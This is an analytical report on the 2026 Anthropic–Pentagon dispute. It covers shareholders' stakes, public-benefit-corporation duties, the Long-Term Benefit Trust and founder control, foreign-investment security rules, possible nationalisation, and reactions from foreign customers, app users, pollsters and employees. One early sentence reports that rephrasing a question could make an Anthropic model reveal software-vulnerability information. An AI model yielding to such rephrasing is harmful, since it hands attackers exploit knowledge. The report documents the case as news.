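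Google probably has more to lose as an Anthropic shareholder than it can gain as a competitor whose Gemini models can take over Pentagon work that Claude loses. Press reports in 2025 put its stake at about 14%, which later share issues will have diluted. Even a 5% stake would have been worth about $75 billion at the offer price. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would then cost Google $750 million, nearly four times the ceiling of its prototype agreement with the Pentagon.

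Amazon has a similar interest in Anthropic's success. It had invested about $8 billion by June and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Roytburg, and Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the preceding quarter. Yet media reports that Roytburg cites suggest that Amazon prompted the June export order. Its researchers found that rephrasing a question could make Fable reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that competing models could find the same ones.

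Amazon may simply have been alarmed, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic first. But Amazon also sells competing models and, as a large government supplier, has its own reasons to help officials. Other shareholders cannot assume that a big strategic investor will side with Anthropic in a dispute with the government just because it would lose money if Anthropic did badly.

Microsoft supported Anthropic in court, partly to protect its own business. It had built Claude into services for the Pentagon, and it filed a brief arguing that the restrictions on contractors created urgent compliance costs, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

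Even SpaceX, whose xAI models compete with Claude at the Pentagon, came to depend on Anthropic as a customer. Augment notes that SpaceX's stock-market filing revealed a contract for xAI to supply Anthropic with computing power, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month. That would be $15 billion a year, nearly as much as Musk had expected SpaceX to earn from all its customers in 2025. A government ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic would now seriously damage one of the Pentagon's most important suppliers.

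The dispute can also affect an investor's other companies. Rao told the court that, over the weekend after the February announcements, a major investor reported that the Pentagon had been asking companies in the investor's portfolio about their use of Claude. Those companies had become unsure whether they could keep using it. A venture fund with stakes in both Anthropic and several defence start-ups might then want Anthropic to settle, even if the fund agreed with Amodei about surveillance.

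Axios expected most institutions to hold shares across the large AI companies instead of betting on one. If a Pentagon contract moves from Anthropic to Google, these investors lose on one holding and gain on another. An order that takes a model away from every customer is more likely to hurt their whole portfolio, because it makes investors wonder which developer will be next.

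## How does national-security work bear on who owns and controls a developer?

Anthropic's directors, the trustees who choose most of them, and the company's seven founders control decisions about its military work. A few people also control OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, though under different legal arrangements. These people will largely determine whether a developer accepts the Pentagon's terms next time, unless a government takes their place.

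### What directors have to balance

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are Delaware public benefit corporations. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires their boards to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit, but does not rank the three. A board considering a defence contract could therefore consider the interests of both the soldiers who would rely on the model and the civilians near a target, and decide how much weight to give each group.

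A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Section 365 also states that directors owe no duty to the people their decisions affect, so a person whom an agency used Claude to watch could not sue the board for ignoring their interests.

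Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under section 367 they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% would have cost about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applied, and about 24,100 shares were enough to meet it. Most pension funds could do that easily, but a protester with ten shares would have to sue jointly with many other stockholders.

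Courts had said almost nothing about these rules until July 2026, when a Delaware judge decided *Drakes Landing*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026) describes the case. MPower, a lender to international students, was short of cash, and a committee of its directors approved a rescue that could raise two investors' stake from about 25% to 85%. Holders of more than half the stock demanded a vote and did not get one, but the judge dismissed the claims. The stockholders had complained only about the search for a better price, and the judge suggested they also needed to show that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests. He read the "sound judgment" condition as excluding only waste, where a company gets essentially nothing in return for what it gives.

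The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested, and they sued without first asking for the company's records. A better-prepared case might go further, and a higher court could disagree with the judge. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their firm is counsel on Anthropic's share offering, so they have an interest in that reading, but Glover and Korn work elsewhere and mostly agree.

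### A contract that breaks the usage policy

A developer of Anthropic's size might have a usage policy that forbids using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon offered it $3 billion a year for a model that the Pentagon could use in any lawful way, including in those weapons, the contract would equal about 4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

A board that accepted could reason that stockholders would gain the income and avoid a fight with the government, that soldiers would be safer with better tools, and that humanity is better off if democracies have the strongest armed forces. A board that refused could reason that the model makes so many mistakes that civilians would die, and that one well-publicised disaster would cost more than $3 billion in other business. Reasonable people hold both views, and neither decision is waste. Section 365 would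 probably protect the directors either way if they had read the test results and had no personal stake in the outcome.

Directors could lose that protection through carelessness or a conflict of interest. A board that approved the contract in ten minutes, without asking the engineers how often the model misidentifies targets, would have trouble showing that it was informed. A director who was also a paid consultant to the main contractor would not be disinterested. Section 365 protects directors but doesn't mention officers, so a chief executive who signed the contract without taking it to the board might have less protection.

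The usage policy is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because the company wrote it and can change it. A developer that secretly made an exception while telling customers and investors that the ban still applied would face more legal risk, under the laws on fraud and deceptive trade. Directors also may not knowingly cause the company to break the law, so they have their own reason to check whether a use that the Pentagon calls lawful is in fact lawful.

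Directors of ordinary companies have nearly as much freedom to refuse a contract as directors of public benefit corporations. Delaware judges rarely second-guess an honest business decision. Alphabet was an ordinary corporation when Google gave up Project Maven, and its directors could defend that choice as good for stockholders in the long run because staff and reputation are valuable. Directors of a public benefit corporation can refuse a profitable contract because they think it would harm people, and can give that as their reason without arguing that the refusal benefits stockholders.

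The law therefore lets a board do almost anything sensible about defence work but gives it very little guidance on what to do. Anthropic recognised a version of this problem early, and explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic's solution was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees use a single Class T share to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which means the trustees manage it for a stated purpose rather than for particular people. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust's share of board seats was to grow in stages, and the trustees get advance notice of certain major board actions. The trustees choose their successors in consultation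 with the company.

The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. It has no economic value, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. The share disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes.

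The trustees can't order Anthropic to accept or reject a Pentagon contract. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and can replace directors, but these are slow ways to influence a negotiation in which the Pentagon may set a three-day deadline, as Hegseth did in February.

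Their majority is also less secure than it looks. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three directors elected by the Trust, three others, and one vacant Trust seat. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public. According to a TechCrunch report summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng, the board's nominating committee can challenge the trustees' decisions on one designated seat of the Trust's four. It can reject their choice of director for that seat, or their removal of one without cause, and put the matter to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. Without the designated seat, the Trust would choose only three of the seven directors.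 Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

For now, the views of Anthropic's founders matter most in its defence work. The company has published no vote by its board or trustees on the Pentagon's terms, and Dario Amodei refused them in his own name. If the founders changed their minds, the trustees could stop them only by being willing to replace directors, and an employee vote could decide whether the trustees succeeded.

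#### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of it. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says both have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the restructuring, notes that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive.

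The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions before they let OpenAI's restructuring proceed. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the company's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. This duty is stricter than section 365, which requires directors to balance those interests with others. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also block a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

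It is unclear how far these powers cover military contracts. A model's reliability in guiding a weapon looks like a safety issue, but an agency's use of a perfectly reliable model to study purchased location data about Americans is more of a civil-liberties question, and the directors could reasonably decide that the condition does not apply to it. The committee's best-known power concerns releases, but a defence agreement often gives a new customer access to a model that OpenAI has already released.

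The Foundation's independence is another weak point. Many of its directors also sit on OpenAI's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, as saying that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, can observe the company's meetings but not vote. Normally, though, Sam Altman or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

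OpenAI also has the best-known example of a board whose formal power was not enough to enforce its decision. In November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed Altman, and employees and investors forced his return within days. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure if they tried to remove directors over a Pentagon contract, especially now that many employees own listed shares.

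#### Founders with the votes

Google, Meta and SpaceX are simpler cases because none is a public benefit corporation. xAI was one in Nevada, but it gave up that status by May 2024, before its first Pentagon agreement and before SpaceX bought it.

Mark Zuckerberg holds 61% of Meta's votes with about 13% of its stock, according to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026). Larry Page and Sergey Brin have held slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes in recent years through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Elon Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, according to regulatory filings from before the company went public.

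| Company | Who elects the board | Public-benefit duty | What could weaken that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four of seven, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | Yes | Founders leave, or employees side against the Trust on one seat |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Pressure from staff and investors, as in 2023 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Page and Brin, if they vote together | No | One founder sells or disagrees |
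| Meta | Zuckerberg | No | Only Zuckerberg's own decisions, in practice |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | No | The same, for Musk |

Founder control makes a company's policy on military work depend on very few people, and a government can put pressure on them in ways it could not on thousands of stockholders. Musk's companies, for example, need launch licences, spectrum and visas from the same government that buys Grok. Founder control doesn't push a company towards military work or away from it. Google's founders had the same power when the company left Project Maven in 2018 as when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025.

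### Security officials inside the companies

Anthropic wants national-security expertise among its trustees, and two of the four current trustees have it. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. According to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment as a trustee, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, welcomed Cuéllar's experience in international affairs because AI was becoming "a defining factor in geopolitical competition".

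The trustees influence contracts indirectly, through their votes on directors. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official whom the Trust elected as a director, is closer to contract decisions because he is one of two members of the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic also created a national-security advisory council in August 2025, whose first members included former senator Roy Blunt, former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan and former CIA deputy director David Cohen. The council can give advice and make introductions, but it has no vote.

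In June 2024 OpenAI gave a former official a vote on its board by appointing Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had recently led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. He also joined the board's safety committee. In June 2025 the US Army, in turn, commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology. They kept their jobs, which raised the question of what they might learn about the Army's plans that would help their employers sell to it.

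Anthropic had Fontaine on its Trust and the advisory council in place when it refused the Pentagon's terms. That is evidence against the view, common among critics, that such appointments prove the military has captured a company. Former officials may be better at spotting a bad contract, because they know how agencies interpret the wording. Their appointment is more likely to change what a company treats as normal than to give the military control of it. A board that includes a former NSA director will probably spend more time on how to do intelligence work well than on whether to do it, and outsiders couldn't tell, because the board doesn't publish its minutes.

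### Foreign money and classified work

A company that wants classified contracts must also show that its foreign investors cannot gain access to secrets. The test is whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, even if the investor has never used that power.

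The company must first report its foreign ties on a government form. These include any foreign holder of 5% or more of a class of its shares, foreign citizens among its directors and senior officers, foreign rights to appoint directors, and foreign debts. It must also report if one foreign customer brings in 5% of its revenue, or if all foreign customers together bring in 30%. A popular AI product could pass the 30% threshold by selling well in Europe and Asia. Reporting a foreign tie does not disqualify a company, but it gives the Pentagon's security agency a reason to look further at who the investor is, which government stands behind it, and how that government has behaved towards American secrets.

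The remedy becomes stricter as the foreign investor's power grows.

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but cannot choose a director | Board resolution | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified information and matters |
| Can choose a director but does not control the company | Security control agreement | Cleared American directors join the board and oversee the classified work |
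| Controls the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps some seats, but the most sensitive information usually needs extra government approval |
| Controls the company, which needs full access | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans exercise nearly all the owner's voting rights, while the owner keeps the profits |

These arrangements work well enough for large defence companies. BAE Systems, a British group, has long run its American business under a special security agreement and does a lot of classified work.

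Suppose an Abu Dhabi state fund bought 8% of a developer and received no board seat. The developer would report the holding, and a board resolution would probably be enough to satisfy the Pentagon. If the fund also negotiated a right to appoint one director, the Pentagon would want a security control agreement. The fund's director could discuss the public chatbot but would have to leave the room when the board discussed the classified version. Public and classified work is harder to keep separate for AI than for aircraft, because the two versions may come from the same training run, and knowledge of the public model's weaknesses could help someone attack the classified one.

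Such investors are already common. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund has backed xAI and Anthropic, and Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round. Humain, a Saudi state company, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before the SpaceX takeover. SoftBank of Japan, a private company, reported owning about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, more than twice the reporting threshold.

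Concentrated control makes these foreign holdings easier to accept. A foreign fund could buy Anthropic's Class A shares for years and still be unable to elect a director, as long as the founders' share remains in force and the founders agree. OpenAI's investors are similarly limited because the Foundation appoints the board. Anthropic's founders presumably wanted protection from impatient stockholders in general, but their share also addresses much of the government's concern about foreign ones.

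Investors can also have influence without votes. A developer that hopes a Gulf fund will put a few billion dollars more into its next round has a reason to keep the fund happy, whatever the charter provides. In a July 2025 message to staff, which Wired obtained, Amodei wrote that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but that a business could hardly operate if no bad person was ever allowed to benefit from it. He distinguished a purely financial stake from building large data centres in the region, which would give authoritarian governments physical control over something important. That distinction is defensible, but it fits poorly with the argument that democracies must keep AI out of autocrats' hands. Anthropic also treated Gulf money differently from Chinese-owned customers, whom it refused outright two months later.

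The FOCI test covers only companies that want classified work. A separate body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, can block or attach conditions to a foreign investment in any American company that makes sensitive technology. A developer with no defence contracts would therefore avoid the annual paperwork, but the government could still scrutinise its investors.

### The state as shareholder

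The American government has recently become an investor itself. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive as grants. It took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A month earlier the Pentagon had agreed to buy enough of the rare-earths producer MP Materials to become its largest shareholder.

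A similar stake in Anthropic would give the government little formal power. Ten per cent of the company would have cost about $150 billion at its offer price. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general votes, so the government would get roughly 5% of those votes and no say over the Trust's seats. It would also get more information and easier access to management, but it has other ways to obtain both.

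A "golden share" would matter more. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the American government received a special share that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. An AI developer could grant the government a similar veto over, say, a sale to foreign owners or the closure of its defence business. The government would then control the few decisions it cared about without buying the company.

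Either kind of stake would give the government a conflict of interest, because the same administration buys models, decides which ones companies can export, and supervises competition between developers. If it had owned a tenth of OpenAI in June 2026, its order against Anthropic's two newest models would have helped its investment. Even an honest official would have struggled to persuade Anthropic's customers that the investment had not influenced the order.

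### Taking control

Full nationalisation would go much further, though American governments have done it in wartime. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under an act of Congress, paid the owners compensation, and returned the lines in 1920. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such an act, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power. A president who wanted to take over an AI company would almost certainly need authorisation from Congress, or a court willing to treat the emergency as exceptional.

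The price would also be a serious obstacle, since the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" and the leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Porcaro, writing before the share sale, argues that the government might avoid most of that cost at Anthropic by taking only the Class T and Class F shares, which together carry control over nearly everything about how the company runs but no claim on its profits. The government would have to pay for these shares, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking. If a court valued control at 1% of the company, the government would owe about $14 billion.

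Porcaro thinks ordinary stockholders might have a weak case for compensation. They would still own their shares, they never had control to lose, and the S-1 had disclosed that the Trust might act against their financial interests. This argument has some merit, because courts usually measure compensation by the owner's loss, not the government's gain, and on paper the holders of the two shares would lose no income.

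But Anthropic's stockholders would have a good argument that seizing control of the company amounts to taking the business, and that foreign customers and key engineers would leave the next day. They could cite the case of a laundry in Omaha that the US Army took over in 1942. The Supreme Court later held that the government owed the owner for the value of the lost customer routes as well as for the use of the building. A court that agreed with the stockholders could order compensation for much of the fall in Anthropic's value, which might be hundreds of billions of dollars.

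The charter would also make it harder for a government to take control. The Class F share lapses when too few founders remain in the company that holds it, so if a government pushed the founders out, the share might lapse after 90 days and the general votes pass to the public. The Class T share has no such expiry. A government holding it could elect a majority of the board, but KSL notes that directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions. That restriction is modest, because under Section 365 directors chosen by the government could give great weight to national defence and claim the same legal protection as the directors they replaced.

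Porcaro describes seizure as unlikely soon, and the government has easier ways to apply pressure, which make it less likely still. In February the Pentagon tried to change Claude's terms by setting a deadline and threatening to use the Defense Production Act, neither of which required it to run an AI company. Seizure makes more sense if officials decide that a model is too dangerous for any private owner, and some developers have been telling them something close to that.

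### Keeping defence work in a separate company

A developer could also put its military work into a subsidiary. OpenAI and Google already do this to a limited extent, with OpenAI Public Sector LLC and Google Public Sector signing the 2025 prototype agreements, while Anthropic signed in its own name. A subsidiary can hire cleared staff, keep its own accounts and hold the security clearance. The Pentagon can let the parent company go without a clearance if the parent's board formally gives up access to the classified information.

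Putting national-security work in a subsidiary helps with security but does much less to address objections of principle. The parent owns the subsidiary, trains the model and collects the profit, so an employee or customer who objects to autonomous weapons has no reason to be reassured that a different legal entity signed the contract. A subsidiary would not have prevented the February dispute either, because the Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's two limits, and the subsidiary could not have supplied that unless the parent agreed.

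A real separation would require different owners. The developer could license a model to an independent defence company, which would adapt it, set its own terms with the Pentagon and answer to its own stockholders. The developer would be further removed from military use but would give up most of its control over it. Palantir already does part of this, but it has had to pass Anthropic's restrictions on to its customers.

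AT&T once ran a nuclear weapons laboratory for the government without taking a profit or fee. In May 1949 President Truman asked the company, then the telephone monopoly, to manage the Sandia laboratory in New Mexico, where engineers turned nuclear explosives into usable weapons. AT&T's manufacturing arm ran the laboratory through a subsidiary from that November until 1993. The government owned the site and paid the costs.

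For an AI developer, the equivalent of AT&T's arrangement would be a government-owned laboratory with its own computers and its own copy of a model, which the developer's engineers would maintain at cost. Nobody could then accuse the company of relaxing its limits for money. A developer of Anthropic's size would lose little income, because it earns so little directly from the Pentagon. It would also be clear that the government, as owner, decides what the laboratory is for. AT&T had no say over where the weapons went, and a developer that wanted to forbid particular uses would have to do so before it handed over the model.

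AT&T took no profit from running Sandia, but its defence work won it the Pentagon's support in an antitrust case. In January 1949 the Justice Department had sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, the same business that took on Sandia. In 1953 the Defense Department urged the attorney general to postpone the case because of the company's defence work, and the 1956 settlement let AT&T keep the manufacturing arm. Sandia was only part of that work, and AT&T might have kept its factories anyway. But a developer facing antitrust questions about its deals with Amazon, Google or Microsoft could benefit far more from the Pentagon's support than from a fee.

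## How do foreign customers, consumers and employees respond?

Founders and directors decide whether a developer takes military work, but customers can stop buying and engineers can leave. In 2026 users deleted ChatGPT in protest, hundreds of employees signed letters, and European officials objected when an American export order took two of Anthropic's models offline. Lasting effects on sales or staffing are much harder to find.

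### Buyers outside the United States

A Dutch hospital that built its records system around Claude would depend partly on decisions by the American government. The June export order, for example, would have cut off its access to Anthropic's two newest models for 19 days. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, American courts can also order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never reach the American government without French approval.

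Both risks come with any American supplier, whether or not it sells to the military. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when the export order arrived. Defence work adds the possibility that the supplier will help American agencies spy on the customer's country. The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI sought in February do little to prevent this, because they mainly protect Americans. Anthropic's policy for national-security users allows foreign-intelligence analysis, which could cover a customer such as a hospital in Rotterdam. OpenAI's terms bar the Pentagon's intelligence agencies from using its service, but a new agreement could change that.

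Governments have acted on this worry before. In 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Germany decided to end a government network contract with Verizon, citing companies' ties to foreign intelligence agencies.

European officials responded to the June order within two days. The European Commission was examining the practical consequences for users and said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She wanted the EU to move quickly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, but also asked for cooperation on powerful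 models.

In practice, both Americans and foreigners lost access to the models under the order that Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) called "Americans-only". If developers learn to sort their users by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreign customers, which would give them a much stronger reason to buy elsewhere.

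No large foreign customer appears to have publicly dropped Claude because of the order. Moving to OpenAI or Google would leave a buyer exposed to the same government. David Linthicum, the analyst Roytburg interviewed, thought foreign customers might gradually move to homegrown models, but that Europe had no real alternative. Many organisations also sign contracts for a year or more, so some that want to leave may not have been able to yet.

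Some European buyers had already chosen suppliers for similar reasons. The French armed forces' agreement with Mistral in January provided for the models to run on French-controlled infrastructure. In 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package, after Washington had sanctioned the court's prosecutor, who reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account. But good substitutes are harder to find for frontier models than for office software.

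The research firm Gartner found in 2025 that 61% of the Western European technology chiefs it surveyed expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. The survey recorded expectations rather than purchases, and it covered cloud services in general. A company worried about geopolitics can also stay with Anthropic and keep a second supplier or an open-weight model ready. Its spending on Claude might hardly change until the next export order, when the company could leave within days.

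Chinese open-weight models have gained users in Asia, but mostly for reasons other than Washington's treatment of Anthropic. Duffy argues that this treatment squandered a "trust premium" that American technology enjoys abroad. She notes that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for more than 40% of new derivatives, which are models built by modifying an existing one. Her figures date from around the start of March, so they cannot reflect the June order, and the February dispute was only days old. Singapore's national AI programme had already started building on Qwen in November 2025 because it wanted a model that handled Southeast Asian languages better.

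For other governments, a supplier's closeness to Washington is an advantage. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system in 2025, only about six months after setting out what it needed. Allies that fight alongside American forces have good reason to want compatible software. In November 2025, the US allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies evidently preferred accepting these conditions to going without American technology. These decisions came before the June order, so we can't infer from them whether it made Gulf buyers more cautious.

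Foreign customers' trust could easily be worth more to a developer than its defence income. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from foreign customers and it lost 2% of that business, its total revenue would fall by 1%, which is more than all its direct government contracts provide.

### ChatGPT users after the Pentagon agreement

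OpenAI announced its classified agreement on Saturday 28 February. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower cited in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). One-star reviews rose 775%. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude took first place in US app downloads the same day.

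Single-day percentages make the reaction look larger than it was. ChatGPT's daily American users fell 13% that Saturday, but many people use it for work or school and need it less at weekends. Compared with the previous week, the fall was about 2%. Claude had also been climbing the rankings in Apple's American store for a month. It was 124th on 28 January and had risen most of the way to the top by 22 February, although climbing the last twenty or so places takes far more downloads than climbing the first hundred.

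The strongest protest lasted a few weeks. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower analysis (Huang, 2026), found that American uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9–15 March at about three times the app's average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March. Futurism reports that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and still 132% higher in April. Some of that increase must reflect growth, because more people had the app to delete. In May, ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach one billion monthly users (Sensor Tower, *State of AI 2026 Report*, 2026).

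Claude's gains lasted longer than the protest. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs from another data firm, Apptopia, shows Claude's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States rising from about 4% in February to 10% in March and 16.6% in July, then slipping to 14.4% in August. Downloads fell much sooner, from 7.4 million in March to 3.2 million in August, so many of the people who tried Claude in the spring must have kept using it.

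In May, 65.8% of Claude's mobile users in the United States also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January. Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers, while Huang thinks that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT did switch. Both could be right, since about a third of Claude's mobile users did not use the ChatGPT app, but more people evidently added Claude to ChatGPT than replaced ChatGPT with it.

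People had other reasons to try Claude. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Anthropic's US advertising spending was nearly 13 times higher in the first quarter than a year before. ChatGPT's share of daily users had already fallen from almost 52% in September to 45.3% in January, according to Apptopia. The Pentagon agreement is a good explanation for the sudden jump at the end of February, but a weaker one for Claude's growth over the following months.

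Organisers of the QuitGPT boycott accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety. In a statement quoted in Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026), they claimed that the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for "killer robots". OpenAI's published terms do restrict autonomous weapons, though weakly. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports that the campaign mobilised over 1.5 million people. That figure is not a count of cancelled subscriptions, which OpenAI has not published.

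Even a large shift among app users would explain little of Anthropic's growth. Sensor Tower expected people worldwide to spend just over $4 billion inside all AI apps in the first half of 2026, not counting subscriptions bought on the web. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion over those six months, mostly from businesses.

### What Americans told pollsters

Morning Consult conducted one of the two polls about the dispute itself for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. It surveyed 1,976 American adults on 25 February, three days before OpenAI's agreement. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. But 56% had heard little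 or nothing about the dispute, so many were giving a first impression.

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. Of these, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth and 21% were unsure. The wording may have favoured Anthropic, because the question described the company's rules as intended "to prevent misuse" and Hegseth's position as support for national defence "without conditions". Voters from military families also sided with Anthropic, by 44% to 35%.

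The party split was much wider in the second poll. In February, 43% of Republicans said AI companies should be allowed to set such limits. In March, when the question named Hegseth, only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic, compared with 78% of Democrats. The questions and samples differ, so we can't use the two polls to measure a change of opinion. Still, people seem to judge the principle partly by which politician is on the other side. A developer may therefore please one half of its market and annoy the other whether it refuses the Pentagon or accepts.

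Neither poll measured whether people would change what they bought. The app data suggest that far fewer people changed what they bought than disapproved of the Pentagon's position.

### Employees at Google and OpenAI

Staff at Google and OpenAI took four collective actions in about two months.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Who took part | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter | Nearly 1,000 people from Google and OpenAI | Refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight |
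| Late February | Letter to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | More than 100 Google AI staff | The same two limits for Google's Gemini |
| March | Brief in Anthropic's lawsuit | More than 30 staff of OpenAI and Google, including Dean | That the court side with Anthropic |
| 27 April | Letter to Sundar Pichai | About 600 Google staff | Refuse all classified military work |

The first letter gained signatures quickly. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* counted 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand. Former employees could also sign, according to Business Insider's Lee (2026).

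Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the employees who joined the court brief did so in a personal capacity. The brief therefore did not put either employer on Anthropic's side. It was still unusual for a company's chief scientist to support a direct competitor in court against a government that both companies supply.

The best-known employee to leave OpenAI was Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, who resigned on 7 March. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Takes Pentagon's $200M Contract After Anthropic Blacklisted for Refusing Surveillance Terms* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI has "an important role in national security", but she objected that surveillance without oversight by judges and killing without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI (making AI systems behave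 as intended), called the agreement's protections "window dressing" but did not resign over them at the time.

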